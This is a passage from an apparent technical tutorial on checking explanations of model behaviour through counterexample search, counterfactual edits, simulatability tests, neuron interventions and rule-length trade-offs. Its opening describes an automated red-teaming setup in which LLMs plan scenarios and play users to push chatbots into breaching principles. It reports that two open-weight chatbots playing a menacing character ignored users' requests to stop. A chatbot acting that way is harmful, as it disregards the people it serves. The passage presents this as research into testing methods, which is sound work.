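One language model plans a scenario, such as a student with an assignment due in an hour. Another plays the student, a monitor rejects messages that don't fit the character or the situation, and a judge scores each of the chatbot's replies against four principles. The scores go to the planner but not to the model playing the student, which keeps the conversation closer to what a real user might write. The planner works through a grid of 64 cells, each combining one of four user goals, one of four ways of pursuing it and one of the four principles, and directs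 new scenarios towards cells with few conversations. Later it also produces variations of scenarios in which the chatbot has already breached a principle.

Ghate and colleagues tested three chatbots in five roles, with 240 conversations for each combination. Their search covered at least 89% of the grid every time. When the planner was given only the instructions, without the grid, the same number of conversations covered 39% to 69%. That comparison somewhat favours the method, which aims for coverage, but the planner without the grid also found fewer kinds of breach, which is stronger evidence. A language model asked for difficult inputs seems to keep returning to similar ideas, so the shop would do well to give it a list of message types instead of asking for "tricky complaints".

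When the chatbots played a menacing game character, the two open-weight ones ignored players' signals that they wanted to stop or tone things down, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the character. A single failure rate would hide this difference, so a report of a breach should also describe its direction. GPT-5-mini ran the whole search, including the judging, so the counts also depend on how it interpreted the instructions.

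Some systems use the counterexamples to improve the rule. *SAGE* (2025) repeatedly tests and revises several competing descriptions of an internal feature. In *Causality by Abstraction* (2026), a language model writes rules for a simulated system and uses them to generate a new input. It then receives the simulator's actual output so that it can correct the rules. This resembles the loop in L*, with a language model in place of the exact algorithm. As with held-out messages, the counterexamples that led to a revision can't also test the revised rule, so the final rule has to be tested on new inputs, preferably including kinds the loop never tried.

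### Reporting the results of a search

Suppose the shop searches for counterexamples to its better rule, "the model marks a message if and only if the customer is unhappy with an order or customer service". It asks a language model to write 100 messages of each of three kinds and gets these results:

| Kind of message | Tried | Disagreements | Share of the shop's mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic complaint | 100 | 88 | 1% |
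| Portuguese | 100 | 30 | 0.1% |
| Complaint after 400 words of praise | 100 | 0 | None in 1,000 messages |
| All | 300 | 118 | |

The rule and the model disagree on 39% of the messages in the search, but on only 1.5% of the shop's ordinary mail. The 39% depends on how many messages of each kind the shop wrote for the search. If it had written 300 sarcastic complaints, the figure would have been about 88%, and with 300 long messages it might have been zero.

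The rates for the separate kinds are more useful. Multiplying each rate by that kind's share of the mail suggests that the rule and model disagree on sarcastic and Portuguese messages amounting to about 0.01 × 88% + 0.001 × 30% ≈ 0.9% of the mail. This assumes that the invented messages are about as difficult as real ones of the same kind, which the shop can check on the few real ones it has. The search gives no information about the other 99% or so of the mail, so the shop still needs its random sample to estimate agreement on ordinary mail.

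Even a rate for one kind of message can mislead if the search adapts to what it finds. Once a program has found a sarcastic message that works, it may produce 40 variations that all exploit the same weakness. RoleFUZZER varies its successful scenarios, so its raw counts have this problem. To provide a baseline, its planner also starts some conversations from a fixed set of ordinary situations, without steering them towards any cell. The shop should likewise keep messages written before the search adapted separate from those written afterwards, and report how many distinct weaknesses it found.

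The number of counterexamples means little unless readers know how much searching was done. Weiss and colleagues gave the search and the random sampler the same 400 seconds, which makes their counts comparable. A report on the shop's rule would state the number of queries, who or what proposed the messages, the kinds of messages tried, the simulator that applied the rule and the stopping condition. It would also include a few of the counterexamples, so that readers can judge whether a customer might send such a message and whether the rule or the model got it wrong.

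The budget matters most when the search finds nothing. The zero in the table gives an upper bound of about 3% for long messages like the ones the language model wrote, and no bound for other kinds. A weak search will also find nothing wrong with a bad rule. The shop can test for this by planting an error. It could remove "or customer service" from a copy of the rule, give the copy to the people running the search without telling them about the change, and see whether they find the messages about unanswered emails. If they don't, their failure to find fault with the original rule is poor evidence for it.

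## Editing inputs and internal states to test what the rule says matters

A rule names the input features that decide the model's output and implies that the others make no difference. The shop can test both claims by editing a message and running the model again. Changing a feature the rule names should change the output (the change test), while changing only features the rule leaves out should not (the stability test).

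Take the rule "the model marks a message if and only if it reports a problem with an order". The shop starts with a message that the model marks and writes three edited versions, which researchers call counterfactual inputs:

| Message | What changed | Rule predicts | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mug arrived chipped. I'm really annoyed." | Nothing | Marked | Marked |
| "The mug arrived safely. I'm really annoyed that I didn't order two." | The problem | Not marked | Not marked |
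| "The mug arrived chipped. I've glued it and I'm really pleased." | The mood | Marked | Not marked |
| "The mug arrived safely. I'm really pleased." | Both | Not marked | Not marked |

The rule passes the change test because the model stops marking the message when the problem disappears. It fails the stability test because the customer's mood also changes the output and the rule doesn't mention mood.

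If the shop had tried only the version that changes both, it would have learned very little, because the result fits both the rule about problems and the rule "the model marks a message if and only if the customer is annoyed." The separate edits count against both rules. The shop's better rule, about customers who are unhappy with an order or customer service, fits all four messages.

The right test depends on whether the rule uses "if" or "only if". The "if" version predicts that the model will keep marking the message as long as the problem remains, so the glued mug is a counterexample. It makes no prediction once the problem is gone. The "only if" version predicts that the model will stop marking the message once the problem is gone, and the glued mug doesn't contradict it.

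A single message could be a fluke, so suppose the shop edits all 60 messages that both the rule and the model mark:

| Edit | Rule predicts | Model does as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the problem, keep the mood | Not marked | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Keep the problem, make the mood cheerful | Marked | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Remove the problem and make the mood cheerful | Not marked | 59 of 60 (98%) |

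The rule scores best on the edit that changes both things, but that edit doesn't reveal the rule's main weakness. Few customers report a problem cheerfully, so the rule can still agree with the model on 94% of ordinary mail. The 35% figure comes from messages that the shop wrote itself, so, like the results of a search, it isn't an estimate of agreement on real mail.

### Keeping an edit clean

It is hard to change exactly one thing in a text. The version with the glued mug changes the mood, but it also makes the message longer and mentions a repair. The shop can word the same change in several ways and check whether the result holds.

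Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of experiment. Their program looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to prompts, most of them from real users. A second language model then edits the prompt to find out what causes the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to max − 1 and then adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, the result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The edits had these effects:

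| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both inputs to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the inputs really do | 73% |

Renaming both inputs shows that the names matter, but doesn't show which name matters. Changing either name alone removes most of the mistakes, so the two names together seem to mislead the model. Removing the surrounding code is a stability test, and its result supports the view that this code is irrelevant.

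Each percentage comes from 30 responses because the model's answers vary between runs. For the same reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about an explanation. Someone who ran each version only once could mistake variation between runs for the effect of an edit.

Even with 30 runs, the standard error of a rate is √(0.25/30) ≈ 9 percentage points when the true rate is near 50%. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points, so it can be off by 26. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, counted it as having no effect if the rate moved by at most 15, and left out everything in between. They also repeated the edits and used a language model to flag those that accidentally changed several things at once, as happened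 in some long prompts. Each of these two checks removed about a tenth of the cases.

Asking the model what would change its answer is not a safe substitute for running the experiment. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that the edits language models proposed to change their answers did not always do so. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, also used edits to check other kinds of explanation, including lists of the words a model called important. Their results depended heavily on the model and the dataset, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

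### Counterfactual simulatability

With a rule as short as the shop's, a person can see at once what it predicts for an edited message. Longer explanations need a simulator, and the test then becomes whether the explanation helps the simulator predict the model's outputs on edited inputs. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. The simulator sees the original input, the model's output and the edited input, and predicts the new output once without the explanation and once with it:

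gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the model's output on 70 of 100 edited messages without the shop's rule and on 79 with it. The rule improves accuracy by 9 percentage points. The normalised gain is this improvement divided by the largest possible improvement, 30 points, which gives 9/30 = 30%.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for explanations written by language models. It scored only the simulator's accuracy with the explanation, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Subtracting the simulator's accuracy without the explanation comes from earlier work by Hase and colleagues (2020). This subtraction matters because a simulator may do well on easy questions without learning anything from the explanation.

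The edited inputs also need to be close enough to the original for the explanation to apply. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from the 2023 paper, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1. The model is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict its answer, the simulator needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't include.

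### Results from 2026

Four studies from 2026 measured this gain, and their results range from a large improvement to harm. In January, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people and language models as simulators in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and edited them in seven ways. Language models wrote three sets of edits freely, GPT-4 made a fourth by changing an assumption behind each question, and the other three followed fixed recipes, such as replacing "all" with "some". The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Some were chains of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and some were post-hoc, in which the model justifies its answer afterwards.

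In the human part of the study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to 700 edited questions. The explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions. A gain that small could easily be chance, unless people changed very few of their predictions. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted GPT-4's answer to a question about police officers. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the edited question.

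The language models gained much more than the people did. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker simulator and 15 for the stronger one, with almost no difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. But both simulators could decline to guess, and part of the weaker one's gain may come from declining less often. Without explanations, its accuracy on one kind of question was only 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The language model that Hong and Roth compared with people matched the people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so a gain for a model doesn't reliably show how much an explanation would help a person.

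Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared more kinds of explanation in June. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to 1,204 follow-up questions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
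|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten in fluent English | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Chains of thought did best by a wide margin, but much of their benefit had little to do with the particular model. GPT-5-mini gained 18.2 points on average when it used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, compared with about 20.3 when it used those models' own reasoning. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The simulator could therefore tell that a question about the eastern office had no answer, which is a fact about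 the passage rather than about how the model reads it. The test is also only a loose check on what decided the first answer, because it used a different question about the same passage each time instead of a small edit to the original question.

Mayne and colleagues used edited inputs closer to the shop's. They turned rows from seven datasets into short descriptions of, for example, heart patients or employees, and asked 18 models for a yes/no judgement and an explanation. Each edited input was another case from the same dataset, and in most of the datasets it differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids impossible combinations of features, though it doesn't always isolate one feature. That is acceptable here because the test measures whether the explanation predicts the output for a new combination, not which single feature caused a change.

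Over 7,000 pairs of inputs, every model's explanations helped simulators predict its behavior. The gain averaged between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points depending on the model, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Five language models acted as simulators, and in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five to the wrong prediction. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

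Results also varied by subject, with an average normalised gain of 43% on diabetes and only 6% on moral dilemmas. Randomness in the models' answers explains some but not most of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain was 35.6%, while a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%.

The August study by Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit. Its simulators read a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change a particular behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of five simulators, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the two models on explanations backed by experiments. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones. They contained specific, confident claims about what would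 change the behaviour, and many were wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so they had more accuracy to lose by relying on these claims.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. Judging a patient from a list of features is an orderly problem, and an explanation can name the features that matter. The August study deliberately collected odd behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations, where a sensible-sounding explanation is more likely to be wrong. The shop's task falls between these two because its messages are free text but the model gives only two outputs. Neither result therefore shows how well the model's own explanation would do there.

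### When simulators ignore the explanation

A good explanation might produce no gain because the simulator doesn't use it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) investigated this by asking language models to predict how text classifiers had labelled held-out texts, such as short biographies sorted by profession. These texts weren't edited, but a simulator can fail to use an explanation whether or not the texts are edited.

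The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet simulators given only a task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. This required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably the same texts were hard for both. Explanations helped only a little for three of the four simulators, and for the fourth the pattern reversed.

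Very different explanations could also lead to the same score. For a classifier that separated dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the dentist label. The simulator averaged 71.2% with each. Poché and colleagues think the simulators were mostly solving the classification task themselves, although they say the results don't prove that the explanations weren't used.

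One existing remedy replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator can't rely on what it knows about surgeons. But this rewards explanations that reveal what the label means. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that merely associated Class_0 with the word "surgeon". It beat all the other concept-based explanations, even though it gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. If the shop hid the word "complaint" in the same way, the rule "Class_0 means complaints" would probably do very well.

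Poché and colleagues recommend several controls:

- Include extra inputs that the model gets wrong, because correct answers reveal less about the particular model.
- Include an explanation that only gives away the meaning of the labels, and check that real explanations do better.
- Use several simulators, prefer capable ones and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough to get stable estimates, and report the size of the gain as well as its statistical significance.
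- Use new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from general knowledge.

Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

The other studies suggest two more controls. One is to give the simulator an explanation from a different model. Mayne and colleagues did this with models that had given the same original answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced a normalised gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other families. Across all five families tested, the difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. In the shop's example, if a rule written for a different complaint detector raised the simulator's score from 70 to 77, only two of the nine points gained with the shop's own rule would be specific to its model.

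The other control is to balance the number of edits that change the output with the number that don't. If only 20 of 100 edits change it, a simulator that always repeats the original output is right 80% of the time. Hong and Roth found in January that simulators tend to repeat the original answer, and that explanations usually weakened this tendency. Karvonen and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of edits that did and didn't change the behaviour.

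### Testing explanations of single neurons

All these tests look only at outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings. This objection doesn't affect the shop's rule, which describes only which messages the model marks. But testing explanations about parts of a network requires access to its internal states.

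Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Shortly before, Bills and colleagues (2023) had used GPT-4 to write short explanations, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in the older language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on sample texts, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,700 explanations, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these 1,700.

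They read each explanation as an "if and only if" rule about when the neuron is active. To look for matching words that leave the neuron inactive, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To look for activity the explanation doesn't cover, they searched a large collection of texts for passages that activate the neuron. They also checked the test sentences by hand. These are some of the errors they found:

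| Explanation | Neuron active, as predicted | Neuron inactive, despite a match | Neuron active, without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | A class on Wednesday | Shopping on Thursday | The Declaration of Independence in Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | Castro taking power in 1959 | An event in 2003 | Revamping a website |
| Colour-related words | A violet and pink sky | Magenta flowers in a garden | Opening a bakery |

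Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. So the neurons were inactive on about a third of the inputs that fitted their explanations, and the explanations missed half of the inputs that activated the neurons. The explanations still carried some information, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 score of zero, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs. Among the 300, a higher original score didn't go with a higher F1 score, but the original scores were all at least 0.8, so they varied too little for this to be strong evidence.

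The original score missed these errors because of the texts it used. Each neuron's score came from ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The five most active texts all contain "2000", so they fit the explanation. The mistake can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share n of all texts contains it, the chance of that is

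1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

For n = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so the explanation would get a perfect score more than 99% of the time, even though its precision is only 50% on a test with equal numbers of examples for the two years. Huang and colleagues caught such errors by writing examples of everything the explanation covers.

### Swapping one activation for another

A neuron might respond reliably to years even if the network never uses its activation to work out an answer about years. To test for this, Huang and colleagues changed activations inside the network while it was running. They used tasks that the network could already do, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". The test goes like this:

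1. Run the network on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the network on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. See whether the network now answers "2001" instead of "2024".

In symbols, with s for the source prompt, b for the base prompt and a for the neuron's activation, the explanation predicts that

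M(b, with a set to a(s)) = M(s)

where M is the network's output. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds. If the answer stays at "2024", the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

The researchers tested explanations about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which covered about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. Swapping one neuron at a time could fail because the computation is spread across many neurons, so they also swapped groups. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by the score of the matching explanation, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. For comparison, they swapped equally large groups of random neurons, and groups whose activation correlated best with the concept on the test inputs.

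On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers were the exception, with more effect than random neurons but far less than those chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect, so swapping neurons could change the network's answers. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed them.

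These results come from an old and fairly small model, and a neuron that has no effect on one task might matter on another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that every failed task makes an explanation less credible. They also suspect that single neurons are the wrong unit to explain, because networks spread a concept over many neurons and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Swapping such a neuron changes more than one thing at once, which is also the weakness of editing both the problem and the mood in the shop's message.

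### Encoded and used information

A network encodes a piece of information if someone can read it from the network's internal state. It uses that information for a task if changing the information in the internal state changes the output. Huang and colleagues' sentence-based test checks what a neuron encodes, and swapping activations checks what the network uses.

Suppose the shop finds a group of neurons that are active on every Portuguese message and no others. The model therefore encodes the language. If the shop gives those neurons the activations they have on an English message and the model's outputs don't change, the model doesn't use them to decide which messages to mark. It could still use the language through other neurons. A rule that mentions Portuguese would need support from a change in the output, not just from neurons that respond to Portuguese.

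Later work has largely moved from neurons to learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders. These features often have plain-language labels too. Ma and colleagues, whose search for counterexamples rejected all 248 of the supposed reasoning features they examined, tested what such features respond to. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading features and their labels helps a simulator predict the effect of an edit. They also tried two other tools. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 proposed edits to prompts for Gemma-3-27B, which here is the chance that the simulator considers an edit that changed the behaviour more likely to do so than one that had no effect:

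| What the simulator could read | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and labelled features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and written descriptions | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only three cases.

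An accurate description of what a model encodes can mislead a reader. In one example, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared elsewhere in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed the setting, Gemma stopped choosing xqc. The written descriptions of Gemma's activations when it chose xqc mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. With these descriptions, the simulator became more confident that Gemma had simply thought of a well-known name.

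Karvonen and colleagues let the simulators read activations but not change them, because intervening would have come close to running the experiment the simulators were supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence about how much the labels help a reader, but not about whether changing the labelled features would change the model's behaviour.

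## The trade-off between a short rule and a faithful one

When an edit or a search turns up counterexamples to the shop's rule, the shop can often remove them by adding a clause. The longer rule matches the model on more messages, but the staff have more to read and remember. If the shop kept adding clauses, the rule could become as unreadable as the model, so the shop has to decide how much extra agreement justifies another clause.

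### Measuring the length of a rule

Researchers measure length in several ways:

- the number of conditions, which are single tests such as "mentions an order"
- the number of clauses or separate rules, each of which may contain several conditions
- for a decision tree, its depth, which is the largest number of tests between the start and an answer
- the description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the rule in some fixed language

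These measures can give different results. A tree of depth 12 applies at most 12 tests to an input, but it can have 2¹² = 4,096 endpoints, each of which amounts to a rule.

Description length is the most general measure. Its theoretical version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. No method can calculate it in every case, so people use estimates. For a list of r rules with l conditions each, *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives an estimate that grows in proportion to (r × l) × log(r × l), slightly faster than the total number of conditions.

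None of these numbers measures how easy a rule is to understand. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. A model's code and weights describe its behaviour perfectly, but a small language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights takes up 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights once would take about 14 years.

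A short rule can still be hard to use. "The model marks a message if it contains an odd number of these five words" is harder to apply in one's head than a list of 50 product names, any of which is enough for the model to mark the message. A rule's length also depends on its vocabulary. The shop's rule about customers who are "unhappy with an order or customer service" is short partly because it relies on the simulator to recognize unhappiness. A rule that spelled out the signs of unhappiness would be far longer.

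### A penalty for each clause

Suppose the shop extends its original rule twice and scores each version on the same 1,000 messages. The two-clause version adds "or asks for a refund". The three-clause version also adds "unless the problem is already solved", which deals with cases like the glued mug.

| Clauses | Both mark | Only rule marks | Only model marks | Neither marks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
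| 1 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 880 | 94.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 22 | 10 | 878 | 96.8% |
| 3 | 89 | 4 | 11 | 896 | 98.5% |

A simple way to choose between them is to subtract a fixed penalty, λ, for every clause:

score = agreement − λ × (number of clauses)

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives a general form of this calculation, in which the length term can also be the depth of a tree, the number of rules or the number of concepts in use. The shop's scores for three penalties are:

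| Penalty per clause | 1 clause | 2 clauses | 3 clauses | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.930 | 0.948 | **0.955** | 3 clauses |
| 0.02 | 0.920 | **0.928** | 0.925 | 2 clauses |
| 0.03 | **0.910** | 0.908 | 0.895 | 1 clause |

A penalty of 0.02 means that a clause has to remove at least 20 more counterexamples per 1,000 messages than it creates. The refund clause removes 30 and creates two, for a net gain of 28, so it's worth including. The "already solved" clause removes 18 and creates one, and its net gain of 17 is too small. With a penalty above 0.04, even the first clause's net gain would be too small, and the shop would choose the rule "the model never marks a message", which has no clauses and 90% agreement.

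The right penalty depends on who will read the rule and how serious a wrong prediction would be, which the shop can't learn from the data. It also depends on the measure of fidelity. IoU rises from 0.50 to 0.74 to 0.86 as the shop adds clauses, so if the shop scored the rules by IoU with a penalty of 0.03, it would choose three clauses instead of one.

Some choices are also close enough that sampling error could change them. The net gain from the third clause is 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.6. A penalty of 0.02, or 2 percentage points, lies inside that interval, so testing on another 1,000 messages might well have led to a choice of three clauses.

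### Curves of fidelity against length

The shop can plot agreement against the number of clauses instead of fixing a penalty in advance. The curve rises from 90% with no clauses to 94.0%, 96.8% and 98.5%. Readers can then apply their own penalty or use another requirement, such as the shortest rule with at least 95% agreement.

The curve can also show useful rules that no penalty would select. Suppose the two-clause rule had only 95.5% agreement. It would beat the one-clause rule only with a penalty below 0.015, and the three-clause rule only with a penalty above 0.03. No penalty meets both conditions, yet someone who can remember only two clauses would want that rule.

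A trade-off curve depends on the method that produced the rules, so a method that is poor at finding short rules makes the model look harder to describe than it is. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests a remedy for some kinds of rule. Exact solvers can already find the best decision tree or rule list of a given size for a dataset. If they are given the model's outputs instead of the correct labels, as in TREPAN, they find the tree or list of that size that is most faithful to the model on that dataset, though it may not be the most faithful on other inputs.

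Extra clauses can fit accidental features of those inputs. The shop could reach 100% agreement on the sample by adding 15 clauses, each quoting in full one of the counterexamples to the three-clause rule. A penalty of 0.01 would rule out these clauses, because each raises agreement by only 0.1 percentage points.

Other accidental clauses look more sensible. Trying many of them inflates the score, just as choosing the best of many rules does. Suppose the shop tries 200 clauses, each of which changes the rule's prediction for six messages in the sample. Suppose also that each clause creates as many counterexamples as it removes in the long run. About three of the 200 (1 in 2⁶) will by chance remove six counterexamples and create none. Each of these will seem to raise agreement from 98.5% to 99.1%.

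To avoid being misled, the shop can use one set of messages to write the clauses, a second to choose the number of clauses, and a third to measure the final agreement. The shop probably thought of the "already solved" clause after reading about the glued mug, so it should also check the 98.5% above on new messages.

On new inputs, fidelity can even fall as a description gets longer. Rao shows that the error of the best possible description never rises when longer descriptions are allowed, but a method working from a sample may not find the best one. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots fidelity against the number of features for three kinds of readable approximation on five datasets. In some of these plots, fidelity reaches a shallow peak and then declines. The curve for FLEX, the method the paper recommends, keeps rising, but FLEX was scored on the same inputs it was fitted to, while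 the other two were scored on new inputs. Its rising curve is therefore weak evidence that extra features would help on new inputs.

### What the theorems rule out

Rao proves that any description much simpler than a model must give a different output from the model on at least one input. "Much simpler" means the description's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant. This is because if a description g gave the same output as the model f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

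The theorem compares the description with the shortest program that behaves like the model, which may be much shorter than the network itself. A network with billions of weights might flag exactly the messages that contain an exclamation mark, and one line of code would describe it perfectly. Since there is no general way to calculate a network's Kolmogorov complexity, the shop can't use the theorem to find out whether its model has a short, exact rule.

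The theorem also doesn't establish how often a simpler description fails. Suppose the shop's model followed the rule about orders exactly, except that it ignored any message containing one of 10,000 order numbers picked at random. An exact description would have to specify all those numbers. The rule without the list is much simpler and, as the theorem requires, wrong about some messages. But if only one message in a million contains a listed number, the rule still agrees with the model at least 99.9999% of the time.

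Suzuki and Wang prove a general result of this kind: a description can be shorter than the thing it describes by any amount you like, and still have an average error as close to zero as you like. They state it for a model and the environment it predicts, but the mathematics is the same for a description and a model. The proof builds an example:

1. Start with a simple model that ignores its input. It chooses from an infinite list of outputs, with probability 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and so on.
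2. Pick an output further down the list that has no short description, such as a very long string of random symbols.
3. Make a complicated model by moving a tiny probability, δ, from the first output to that one.
4. Any program for the complicated model also reveals the chosen output, because one can compare the two models' probabilities until a higher one turns up. The program must therefore be about as long as the shortest description of that output.
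5. The average difference between the two models is at most a constant times δ², so a small enough δ makes it negligible.

The two theorems are compatible because Rao's is about whether there is any difference, while Suzuki and Wang's is about its average size. In their example, the simple model's probabilities are slightly wrong for every input, but the average error is tiny.

The result shows that such examples exist, not that real networks resemble them. It assumes infinitely many possible inputs and outputs, and it measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, rather than by the share of labels that differ. So it doesn't guarantee the shop a short rule with high agreement, but it does refute the idea that a much shorter description must have a large average error.

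Some of Rao's further claims don't hold as stated, including the claim that a description simpler than the model always has an average error above zero. This can fail if some inputs never occur. For example, the short rule's average error is zero if no customer ever sends any of the 10,000 order numbers. Suzuki and Wang avoid this problem in a related result on exact matches by assuming that every input has a positive probability.

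When a model's yes/no outputs are random, the only exact description is a table of every output, and a very short rule will almost certainly be wrong often. Rao makes the stronger claim that any description even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is incorrect, because storing three quarters of the table and answering "yes" for the rest would be wrong on only about one eighth of inputs. Rao's argument does work for descriptions shorter than about 18% of the table, because there are so few of them that probably none would match the random outputs on more than three quarters of inputs.

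Rao also presents a theorem as evidence of diminishing returns from longer explanations. The theorem applies only beyond some unspecified length, and it is trivially true once a description is long enough to be exact, because the error then stays at zero. So it doesn't show that the shop's fourth clause will help less than its third.

Suzuki and Wang's main theorem concerns explanations that are completely faithful, meaning that one can calculate the model's exact output probabilities from them. Leaving out constants and small logarithmic terms, it states that

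average surprise + average length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output, so it is low for a good model. If the correct outputs are long and complex, like essays or pictures, no explanation of a good model can be both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for the application. They acknowledge that the complexity term is practically impossible to compute and leave limits on nearly faithful explanations to future work.

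This theorem puts no useful limit on the shop's rule. The model's only outputs are "marked" and "not marked", and a very short program can print either one. The right-hand side is therefore at most a constant, however complicated the model's way of choosing between them is.

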